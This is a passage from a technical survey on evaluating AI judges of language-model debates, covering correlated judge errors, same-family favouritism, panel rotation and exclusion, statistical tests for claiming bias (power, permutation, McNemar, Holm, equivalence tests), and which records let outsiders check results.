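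### Do stronger judges make more independent mistakes?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on 400 pairs of written answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 88.2% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
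| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All eleven | 78% | 91.5% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Voting barely improved accuracy for the three strongest judges, whose majority would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. This panel had the lowest effective number in the table but was also the most accurate. The effective number therefore indicates how much voting adds, but it is a poor way to choose between panels whose members differ in ability.

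The correlation of 0.56 may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and those disagreements will count as shared errors. If 4% of labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of pairs, their recorded errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested small judges that erred on more than a third of pairs. Kohli avoided this version of RewardBench because AI models helped produce some of its labels.

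An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who err together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs of answers where the judges most prone to position bias had strongly supported the answer originally marked correct. The majority vote became less reliable, even though the average correlation between votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Evaluators should therefore check the correlation between each pair of judges as well as the average.

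An open motion has no answer key, so the effective number of independent judges can't be calculated without some other standard for the quality of verdicts. Agreement between judges can't serve as that standard, because judges also agree when they are all right.

### One judge voting several times

The simplest panel is one judge that votes several times, and it may be worth little more than a single vote. Yang and colleagues, whose debate software discarded the raw replies, tested such juries on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of written answers meant to be hard for judges. For Qwen3 models, the errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, so five votes were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.664 to 0.706, and five votes were worth 1.3 or 1.4.

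Qwen3-1.7B is a poor example of correlated errors keeping a larger jury from improving, though Yang and colleagues present it as one. It was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, a majority of five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%.

On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, and accounting for the correlation between votes reduced the error to 0.8 points. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than predicted for independent judges.

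Repeated votes sometimes help more than this. In D3, five jurors without personas agreed with people nearly nine percentage points more often than one juror did, probably because that judge's mistakes were much noisier and repeated votes remove noise.

### Letting the judges confer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested two ways for judges to use each other's opinions. In one, a judge scored two written answers, a critic encouraged to disagree responded, and the judge could then revise its scores. In the other, a meta-judge read several judges' separate verdicts and gave its own. Ma and colleagues then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how often it stayed the same. These are the results on MT-Bench with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, critic and meta-judge:

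| Change | Judge alone | One round with a critic | Three rounds | Meta-judge reading four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| One answer gets longer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Prompt says most people prefer one answer | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Judge reasons before reading the answers | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 87.3% |

Consistency fell on all four tests after the first round for every pairing of judge and critic, and it recovered little in later rounds. The meta-judges performed similarly to the single judges, and somewhat better when the answers were swapped, provided they had enough verdicts to read.

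Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies biases, but their measure counts every changed verdict, whatever the cause. A critic encouraged to disagree may make the judge less predictable, which would lower all four scores even if no bias grew. Repeating the discussion with nothing changed would show how much of the fall is noise.

The critic's biases also seem to matter. When Ma and colleagues used a critic modified to ignore answer order, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict after the answers were swapped 83.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% without a critic.

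*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found that separate votes work better than discussion. Two panels that voted separately were 2% to 13% less likely than their best member to change their verdict when the answers swapped places. Discussion between copies of Qwen3-4B raised the rate of changed verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy comparisons. It is unclear whether discussion helped a 30B Qwen model on hard comparisons, because its rate with discussion was 51.8% and the paper gives its rate without discussion as 64.9% in one place and 41.3% in another.

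Discussion can also erase useful disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of discussion raised the share of items on which a panel reached consensus from 38.7% to 93.8%. If judges will confer, the evaluator should record their separate verdicts first, since a split panel is a sign that the debate was close.

### How much does the choice of judges change the results?

Awuni and colleagues compared the verdicts of several judge panels with those of a balanced panel, which combined all four model families in the study. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

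Favouritism probably doesn't account for all of that, because other changes to the panel also altered the results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A panel of only Qwen judges differed from the balanced panel on 22.1% of outcomes. A panel of only Gemma judges differed on 58.3%, mostly because Gemma's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Isolating the effect of family would require comparing the panel that contains a relative with a panel of the same size and quality that contains none.

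### Exclude, balance or rotate?

*CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, treats a panel of judges from different families as a way to cancel same-family preference. This works only if the judges from each debater's family favour that debater by the same amount.

Suppose the available judges are GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. The GPT judge adds 6 percentage points to a GPT debater's chance of getting its vote, the Claude judge adds 2 points for a Claude debater, and there is no other favouritism. An evaluator could have all four judges read every debate (balancing), leave out judges from the debaters' families (exclusion), or give each motion to one judge in turn (rotation). The middle columns show how much favouritism raises GPT's average share of the votes.

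| Rule | GPT against Claude | GPT against Mistral | Readings per debate | Same-family verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 point | 1.5 points | 4 | On every debate with a relative on the panel |
| Exclude | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 | None |
| Rotate | 1 point | 1.5 points | 1 | On some debates, with no other judge to compare |

Balancing leaves GPT with a one-point advantage over Claude, (6 − 2)/4, because the two judges' favouritism is unequal. GPT's advantage over Mistral is larger because the panel has no judge from Mistral's family. Rotation leaves the same average advantage, but the verdict on a single debate also depends on which judge was assigned to it.

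Zhu and colleagues designed CyclicJudge to reduce the cost of using several judges. It shuffles the questions, then assigns the judges in a fixed cycle, so each judge scores equally often and their differences from the panel's average cancel. They tested it on MT-Bench, using the same five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer the questions and judge the answers. Each method used five judge calls per question. In the formulas, $N$ is the total number of judge calls. The formulas omit the variance from the choice of questions because it is the same for every method.

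| Method | Remaining variance | How often the top model differed from the full panel's |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | The judge's own lean never averages out | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | $(\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}})/N$ | 32.8% |
| All five judges score one answer | $(5\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}})/N$ | 27.2% |
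| Judges rotate over five answers | $(\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}})/N$ | 20.0% |

Rotation reduced the variance by about 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. With 50 calls per question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 0.2% of the time under rotation, but still differed about half the time with the single judge.

These savings would be smaller for debates. Zhu and colleagues' budget counts judge calls but not the cost of producing answers, and rotation used five new answers for each one the all-judges method used. A long debate may cost more to produce than to judge. For a fixed number of debates, the score is more precise if every judge reads every transcript, and rotation only reduces the number of readings.

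Some of the variance that rotation removed came from some judges scoring more leniently than others. A judge that has to name one winner can't be lenient to both debaters, so debates have less of this variance to remove.

If the debaters swap sides, the same judge should read both debates on a motion. Otherwise, model X might argue yes before a judge inclined to vote yes and no before a judge inclined to vote no, which would give X an advantage in both debates.

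Rotating judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. On simulated therapy sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own work 0.41 points above the panel's average on a five-point scale, and scored every other model below the average. Rotation also leaves in place any bias that the whole panel shares, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

Of the three rules, only exclusion fully removes a judge's favouritism towards its own family. Better instructions are unlikely to replace it, since Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers about as much with a scoring rubric as without one. But exclusion doesn't remove a judge from another family that has the same tastes.

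It also changes the panel from one contestant to the next. In *HistGramBench* (2026), a test of redrawing mathematical diagrams, two judges normally decide and a third resolves disagreements. Three contestants share a family with one of the judges, so only two judges are eligible and one of those decides alone. The two disagree on 18% to 27% of the facts they judge for these contestants. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, switches from the median of three scores to the mean of two. Debate evaluators can avoid such changes by keeping a reserve judge from a family that isn't competing.

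Losing a judge removes less information than it seems to, because judges' errors are correlated. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, four judges provide as much information as 1.84 independent ones, three as much as 1.68, and two as much as 1.44.

### Keeping the excluded verdicts

Exclusion protects the ranking from same-family favouritism, but its larger drawback is that the evaluator can't tell whether there would have been any. If the GPT judge never reads a debate involving a GPT model, its same-family lift can't be calculated.

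A reasonable solution is to have the related judges read every debate too, and store their verdicts without counting them. This is inferred from the studies above, none of which tried it on debates, though two benchmarks have done something similar. *HistGramBench* records the second eligible judge's answers without using them. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, kept every judge's decisions and later rescored eleven models without the judge from their own provider. The top model stayed the same, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.945 with the original.

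A drop in a model's score after its own provider's judge is excluded doesn't prove favouritism. In the rescoring, removing a lenient judge lowered a model's score more than removing a strict one, so *DistressBench* compared each drop with the drop expected from losing that particular judge. After this adjustment, no model had gained materially from having its own provider's judge on the panel.

Storing the extra verdicts for debates would take fairly few additional resources because it needs no new speeches. In the four-family experiment outlined earlier, with 600 debates and 4,800 verdicts, the 2,400 verdicts from unrelated judges would determine the ranking, and the other 2,400 would be used only to measure same-family lift. Adding a fifth judge from a family with no debater, who also reads every transcript twice, would add 1,200 verdicts and give every debate three judges whose verdicts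 count toward the ranking.

The evaluator should decide which verdicts count before seeing any of them. Otherwise, the evaluator would be tempted to readmit a related judge because its lift looked small or because including it made the ranking look better.

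## Which statistical tests must a claim of bias pass?

The stored verdicts of a related judge will nearly always show a lean, because two judges rarely support a debater equally often. Before calling the lean a bias, an evaluator has to show that it is too large to come from noisy verdicts or chance in the selection of motions. A statistical test can show this, but it can't show that the judge was wrong, which requires a quality anchor, or that the judge leaned because it and the debater belong to the same model family.

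### Why the motion is the unit of analysis

Verdicts on the same motion tend to go the same way. One side may be easier to argue, the judge may already agree with it, or one debater may happen to know the subject. In Llama-2-7b's debates against itself, the second verdict on a motion nearly always matched the first. Repeated verdicts on the same transcript have even more in common. A test that treats all these verdicts as independent evidence will find leans that aren't there.

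Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a similar problem on MGSM, a set of school maths questions that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for the correlation between translations of the same question raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so MGSM's 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

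The simplest remedy is to reduce each motion to one number before testing. For a same-family lift, that number is the share of the related judge's verdicts that went to the debater, minus the share of the other judges' verdicts that did. The sample size is then the number of motions. Two nearly identical motions, such as banning cars from cities and making city centres car-free, should count as one.

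### How many verdicts does it take to detect a lean?

Suppose that every verdict is on a different motion, and that an unbiased judge would pick each party half the time. Evaluators usually choose a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no lean. They also usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a lean that exists. If the judge really picks one party with probability $p$, the number of verdicts needed is

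$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

Reliably detecting a 55:45 lean takes about 780 verdicts, and detecting a 60:40 lean takes about 195. With only 100 verdicts, the chance of detecting a 60:40 lean is about 50%.

If there are $m$ verdicts on each motion and the correlation between them is $r$, the evaluator has to multiply these numbers by $1+(m-1)r$.

| Verdicts per motion | Correlation | Multiplier | Needed for 55:45 | Needed for 60:40 |
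|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 780 verdicts, 780 motions | 195 verdicts, 195 motions |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1,170 verdicts, 585 motions | 293 verdicts, 147 motions |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1,950 verdicts, 488 motions | 488 verdicts, 122 motions |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2,886 verdicts, 722 motions | 722 verdicts, 181 motions |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4,290 verdicts, 429 motions | 1,073 verdicts, 108 motions |

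Extra verdicts per motion reduce the number of motions needed, but only up to a point. If verdicts on the same motion have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 55:45 lean takes at least 390 motions, however many verdicts there are on each.

The correlation $r$ depends on which lean the evaluator is testing. If the easier side of a motion nearly always wins, verdicts on the same motion are strongly correlated when the test is for a lean towards the yes side. But two debaters who swap sides will then usually win one debate each, so $r$ is negative for a lean towards a debater and the multiplier falls below 1.

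### A claim against one family

In this invented example, a debater from model family F argues 120 motions, taking the yes side on half of them. A judge from F and three judges unrelated to either debater read each transcript twice, with the labels exchanged the second time. F's judge gives F's debater 62% of its verdicts and the others give it 53%, so the same-family lift is 9 points. The lift varies between motions with a standard deviation of 0.45, or 45 points. Its standard error is

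$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 0.041.$$

The 95% interval is 9 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1 to 17 points. The lift is 2.19 standard errors from zero. If there were no real lift, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 3% of the time (a p-value of about 0.03).

Treating all 960 verdicts as independent would have given a standard error of 3.6 points and a p-value of 0.014. That difference matters when the evaluator tests more than one family.

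This calculation assumes that the average lift over 120 motions is normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this assumption are usually too small when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One way to check is to recalculate the interval and p-value by resampling the motions.

### Resampling the motions

To get an interval from a motion-level bootstrap, the evaluator draws 120 motions at random from the original 120, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator keeps all the verdicts on each drawn motion together and recalculates the lift. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results estimates how much the lift would vary with other motions of the same kind. Awuni and colleagues resampled whole prompts 2,000 times to get the interval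 around their overall lift of 0.067.

A bootstrap is convenient when the standard error has no simple formula, but it is unreliable on small samples. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere below 100 items. In one demonstration with 20 items, 95% intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time.

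A permutation test shows how often a lift this large would arise if F's judge were interchangeable with the others. On each motion, the evaluator keeps each judge's verdicts together but shuffles the judges' names, then recalculates the lift. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a lift at least as far from zero as the observed one. Awuni and colleagues ran 5,000 shuffles and report a p-value of 0.0002. This is about the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles can give, so the true p-value may be lower.

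A coarser test, which shuffled the family labels, gave a p-value of 0.038. There are only 24 ways to match four judges with four families. If the test drew from these, the true matching would come up in about 4% of shuffles, so the p-value could hardly have been lower. Testing on nearly 200 prompts gives good evidence about these four judges, but four families are too few to show much about model families in general.

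### Comparing verdicts in pairs

McNemar's test compares paired verdicts, such as those of two judges on the same transcripts. Suppose F's judge and an unrelated judge each give one verdict on all 120 debates, and they agree on 90. In 21 of the other 30, only F's judge picks F's debater, and in nine, only the unrelated judge does. The 90 agreements don't show which judge favours F more, so the test uses only the 30 disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur about 4.3% of the time.

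With so few disagreements, the exact version of this test gives p-values that are a little too high. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of 0.029.

McNemar's test also works for one judge before and after a change, such as a presentation swap. In the fact-checking debates of *Debate-to-Detect*, 12 of 200 verdicts changed when the other side opened. For significance at the 5% level, at least ten of the 12 would have had to change in the same direction. If each motion has several pairs, the evaluator should go back to averages for each motion, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent.

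### Adjusting for side and speaking order

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate the lift when the design isn't perfectly balanced, for example because some debates failed and F argued yes more often than no. If $p$ is the chance that a verdict on motion $i$ goes to F's debater, one suitable model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + (\beta+b_i)\,O + (s+u_i)\,S + f\,T + v_i.$$

$O$ is 1 for F's judge and 0 for the others. $S$ is 1 when F argues yes and −1 when it argues no, and $T$ is 1 when F speaks first and −1 when it speaks second. The main result is $\beta$, the average extra support from F's judge. The terms $b_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ allow that extra support, the advantage of the yes side, and F's general chances to differ between motions. (If F argues only one side of each motion, $u_i$ and $v_i$ can't be separated, and one of them is enough.)

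A change from 53% to 62% raises the log-odds by 0.37. The model's $\beta$ would probably be somewhat larger, because it measures the change on a given motion rather than in the overall percentages.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes a mixed model with a separate baseline for each prompt, which corresponds to $v_i$. A claim of favouritism also needs $b_i$, which allows F's judge to favour F more on some motions than on others. Without it, the interval around $\beta$ may be too narrow.

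*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tests for self-favouritism in much the same way. Its statistical model includes an interaction between the judge and the AI model being judged, so that a generally generous judge doesn't look biased towards itself. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data.

### When the evaluator tests several families

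Suppose the evaluator also tests families G and H on 120 motions each, with the same standard error. G has a lift of 5 points (p = 0.22) and H has a lift of 2 points (p = 0.63). If none of the three judges were biased and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%, compared with 5% for a single test.

Holm's correction brings that chance back to 5% or less. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3 (about 0.0167), the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. F's p-value of 0.03 is above 0.0167, so the claim fails. The analysis that treated all the verdicts as independent gave a p-value of 0.014, which would have passed.

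Yang and colleagues ran 18 McNemar tests of whether one judge was more accurate than the next smaller or older model from the same developer. If there were no real differences, 18 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. After Holm's correction, only two improvements remained significant, both between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B.

Awuni and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead. It limits the expected share of false claims among those made, which suits screening many judges for ones worth investigating. Holm is better when each result is a public accusation against a named model family. Both corrections give the same results here, since F fails both and all four of Awuni and colleagues' families would pass both.

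Arawjo recommends less strict procedures, such as Romano–Wolf, which accounts for the correlation between tests that share items. These procedures help most when the tests are nearly duplicates, so the claim against F would probably still fail.

The correction has to cover every test that could have led to a claim of bias. If the evaluator also tested each of the three judges for bias towards the first speaker, the yes side and longer speeches, there were 12 tests, not three.

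### More motions

With 300 motions and the same estimates, F's lift would have a standard error of 2.6 points, a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points and a p-value of about 0.0005. It would easily pass Holm's correction. The number of motions needed for 80% power before correction is

$$\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.45}{0.09}\right)^2 \approx 196.$$

Reliably detecting a 9-point lift at Holm's strictest threshold takes about 262 motions. With the original 120, the chance of detecting it was only 42%.

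The evaluator can't keep adding motions until the result is significant. Testing at 120 motions and, if the result is not significant, again at 300 raises the false-alarm rate of a 5% test to nearly 9%. It is cleaner to treat the first 120 as a pilot and test only on new motions. The pilot's estimate may also be too high, especially if the evaluator followed up on F because its lift was the largest of three. If the true lift is 5 points, the test needs about 635 motions for 80% power, even before correction.

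Miller's sample-size formula separates noise that repeats can reduce from variation between questions, so an evaluator with pilot data can calculate whether to spend the budget on repeats or new motions.

### How large does a lean have to be to matter?

With enough motions, even a lean of half a point would be statistically significant, so the evaluator should decide beforehand on the smallest lean that would matter. In a ranking, a natural choice is the smallest lean that could reorder neighbouring debaters. Suppose two neighbours are 2 points apart in their share of the votes, and F's judge is one of three on the panel. A lift of about 6 points from that judge could reorder them, because it would change the panel's vote share by about 2 points.

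Even with 300 motions, the interval of 4 to 14 points includes values below 6. The evaluator could say that F's judge leans towards F, but not that the lean is large enough to change the ranking.

Awuni and colleagues compared their lift of 6.7 points with the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The lift was larger than eight of the gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. They rightly call this a comparison of scale, because a lift in one judge's support isn't the same quantity as a leaderboard win rate.

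Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 53 published win-rate improvements on benchmarks with AI judges, and 70% were smaller than the benchmark could reliably detect. In Anand's own comparisons of written answers, a system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when the judge saw its answer first, which is more than the median published improvement of about 7 points.

Anand also found that in such pairwise comparisons, judges differed little in how they rated particular systems compared with how much the systems themselves differed. With unlimited items, a single judge could reach a reliability of 0.986 out of a maximum of 1. How much room this leaves for favouritism depends on how widely the systems differ. At that reliability, the spread of judge-specific differences is about 12% of the spread of real differences between systems. If win rates typically differ from the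 average by 20 points, the judge-specific differences are typically 2.4 points, which could still reorder systems with similar win rates.

### What it takes to claim that there is no bias

H's p-value of 0.63 doesn't show that its judge is unbiased. An equivalence test could support that claim, because it assumes a meaningful bias until the data rule one out. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 6 points either way, and calls any bias negligible only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. (A 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided 5% tests, one at each end of the margin.) H's lift of 2 points has a 90% interval of about −5 to 9, which extends past the margin. After 120 motions, the evaluator can't conclude either that H's judge is biased or that any bias is negligible.

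Even if the true lift is exactly zero, a test needs about 480 motions to have an 80% chance of showing that the lift is within 6 points of zero, and about 1,930 to have the same chance of showing that it is within 3 points. "We found that any bias is below 3 points" is therefore a much stronger claim than "we found no evidence of bias", which can be made without passing such a test.

Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which an effect counts as negligible if its whole credible interval falls within a "region of practical equivalence". They cite a common default region of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. For a judge who would otherwise be evenly split, a shift of 0.18 raises one debater's share from 50% to 54.5%. This 4.5-point increase is four times AlpacaEval's median gap, so a judge could pass the test with the default region and still reorder a leaderboard.

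### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

An evaluator who has already seen the verdicts can usually find a reasonable-looking analysis that makes a judge's measured bias larger or smaller. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-analysis of studies that used AI models to label data. The re-analysis found that choosing the model and prompt to get a desired result could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

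The plan should therefore fix the main test, the smallest lean that matters, the number of motions and which tests the correction covers. It should also say how to score ties and when to exclude a judge. Awuni and colleagues used a timestamped split to assign about a third of their prompts to a confirmatory set before the analysis. On those 62 prompts alone, the lift was 0.062, with a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.086, so the result doesn't depend on the prompts used for exploration.

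The evaluator can also run the whole procedure on a case where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is a false alarm. For debates, the evaluator could have one unrelated judge read every transcript twice and treat one set of verdicts as if it came from F's judge. A more demanding check calculates each unrelated judge's extra support for F. If one of them favours F as much as F's own judge does, family is a doubtful explanation.

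### Trying other reasonable analyses

A fixed analysis plan prevents an evaluator from choosing the most convenient result, but the planned analysis may be unusual. The evaluator should also report the results of other defensible choices, such as dropping ties instead of counting them as half a win, or leaving out one judge at a time.

Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of such choices and found a median lift of 0.105, higher than their main estimate of 0.067. All 72 results were positive, but they aren't separate confirmations, because they reuse the same answers and many of the same verdicts. A problem in the shared data would affect them all.

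*Play Favorites* also varies its regression, but its standard for a single result is looser. It calls a judge's self-bias significant if the 90% interval excludes zero. If nine judges were all unbiased and the tests were independent, that rule would produce at least one false claim of bias 61% of the time. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they use White standard errors, which allow for some scores being noisier than others but not for correlation between scores on the same prompt.

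### How published guidance compares

Official guidance supports most of these steps but doesn't set a rule for claiming bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends power analysis, validating automated scores against human judgments and checking the grader for bias, but it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), which introduced a draft for public comment, lists analysing and reporting results as one of the draft's three parts.

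NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, is closer to the procedure here, since it recommends that evaluators use mixed models and state what they are generalising to. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them, because two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set. The interval of 1 to 17 points for F applies to the wider set of motions like the 120 in the experiment. An evaluator interested only in those 120 debates would need enough repeats to remove the judge's noise, but would not need more motions.

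Messing applies the same reasoning to judges and prompts. In two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt wording were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval keeps shrinking while the result still depends on one judge and one prompt. Even with 300 motions, the result for F is about one judge with one set of instructions. To claim that F's models favour their own family in general, the evaluator would have to test several judges from F with differently worded instructions.

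Arawjo gives the most detailed advice on small samples and warns against relying on a judge just because it agrees with people. In simulations of win–loss scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, often called "almost perfect" agreement, still produced false positives about 37% of the time. A judge with a small but consistent bias will repeatedly find the same false difference. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of items, using those labels to estimate the judge's error, and correcting the full results.

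Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition. That may be enough to correct a comparison between two debaters, but it is far too few to measure the judge's bias. If the difference between the judge's and people's verdicts also has a standard deviation of 45 points across motions, human verdicts on 30 motions give 80% power to detect a lean only if it is at least 23 points.

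## What records let an outsider check the result?

A good analysis plan can't help if the saved verdicts differ from the ones the judge gave. That may have happened in the debates Yang and colleagues held between judge models. Accuracy rose by 0.317 when a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, debated a strong one, GLM-5.1, but the software had recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A. Accuracy rose almost as much when Qwen3-1.7B debated two other strong models, but by only 0.005 to 0.050 when both models were strong or came from the same family.

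The weaker model seems to have learned from the stronger one, but a default vote for A can look like a change of mind. The software also kept the previous verdict whenever it couldn't read a later reply, which can make a model appear to have held firm. Nobody can count either kind of error without the raw replies or a record of which ones the software failed to read.

Default votes probably don't explain the whole gain. If A was the right answer about half the time, about 63% of first-round votes would have to have been defaults to raise accuracy by 0.317, even if correct verdicts later replaced all of them. That is a high share, although Mistral 7B did worse as a judge in Cao and Zhao's tournament. The rest of the gain may not come from good arguments either. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, the final accuracy was 0.897, close to the 0.900 that GLM-5.1 scored when judging alone, so the smaller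 model may simply have adopted GLM-5.1's verdicts.

### How a default vote creates a lean

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in which debater X is always labelled A. It gives a readable verdict in 80 of them, 40 for each debater, and in the other 20 it leaves out the line that the software looks for.

| What the evaluator does with the 20 | X | Y | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records them as votes for A | 60 | 40 | 60% |
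| Scores them as ties | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Drops them | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Reads the replies and finds 8 for X and 12 for Y | 48 | 52 | 48% |

The default votes create a 60–40 lean towards X, although the judge slightly preferred Y. Swapping sides doesn't remove this lean if X keeps its label. If the evaluator also swaps the labels, the default votes are split equally between X and Y, but then the judge seems to prefer whichever debater is labelled A.

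Unreadable replies can be common enough to skew a result. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that about 9.7% of outputs were malformed or missing when 14 models checked feedback on code. If that share of verdicts defaulted to A in an otherwise even contest, A would win about 55% of the time. With enough debates, the difference from 50% would be statistically significant.

### What to keep

| Record | Question it answers |
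|---|---|
| Full transcript, as written and as the judge saw it | Did the software cut or change a speech? |
| Raw judge replies | Did the software read the verdict correctly? |
| Parsing status and default rule | Did the judge cast this vote, or did the software? |
| Every verdict, by judge, repeat and round | How noisy was each judge, and did one judge decide the result? |
| Exact prompts for debaters and judges | Did the instructions favour a side or a style? |
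| Model versions, providers and settings | Which model was this, and how did it run? |
| Date and time of each call | Did a hosted model change partway through? |
| Random assignment of sides, order, labels and judges | Did one debater get a better draw? |
| Exclusions, with dates and reasons | Did the evaluator drop inconvenient results? |
| Failed and refused debates | Could the missing debates change the ranking? |

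Several of these items come from the audit trail that Yang and colleagues now recommend. That trail includes the number of readable verdicts, the default rule, the raw outputs and each round's verdicts.

Raw replies also show whether the judge followed its instructions. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports that many widely used judges don't faithfully follow the scoring scheme they receive, and that Bradley-Terry ratings hide the problem by turning the judges' verdicts into a plausible ranking. In Moniri and colleagues' debates, the judge scores both debaters before it names a winner, so anyone with its replies could count how often the winner had the lower score.

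The log should include the exact input to every model call, because a list of speeches in order doesn't show what a debater had read before writing each one. Google's engineers had a similar problem with an AI agent, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese report on a Google post of 16 October 2026. The agent searched some documents before it had received the instructions for the search, because the two steps ran in parallel, and a plain chronological log made this hard to see. In a debate, the same fault could lead a debater to rebut a speech it never received.

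### A tool that keeps most of these records

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that runs several benchmarks with any judge the user chooses. The benchmarks use written answers, not debates. Each run saves the exact command, every setting including defaults, the start and end times, the software versions and a table of the individual comparisons. It also counts wins, losses, ties and missing results.

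JudgeArena stores one hash of the judge's prompts and another of the list of questions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single word changes the fingerprint. Comparing hashes shows whether two runs used different prompts, but nobody can recover a prompt from its hash, so the evaluator has to publish the prompt as well. An evaluator who fears that published debate motions will end up in training data can also publish a hash of the records now and the records later, so that anyone can confirm they haven't changed.

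The software also logs the changes it makes to a text before the judge sees it. In a test of eight models with 33,656 comparisons, it removed reasoning traces from 12,663 answers. It shortened an overlong answer in 164 comparisons, 67 of which involved one model, SmolLM3-3B. If a debate program cut the end off long transcripts, it would put the last speaker at the greatest disadvantage.

Good records don't make up for a missing control. The judge in that test read each pair in only one order and gave scores without an explanation, so the records can't show whether it had a position bias. An outsider could also reproduce biased verdicts, since Norman and colleagues found judges that were consistent but biased.

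Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adjust the judge's settings until a favoured method wins. They hope that default settings and shared records will prevent this. But the records of a published run don't cover unpublished runs, so evaluators should log abandoned runs too.

### Recomputing, judging again and rerunning

An outsider can check a result in three ways, and a change in a hosted model affects each differently.

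| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | If a hosted model changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score | Saved verdicts, assignments, exclusions, scoring rules | Errors in arithmetic, convenient exclusions | No effect |
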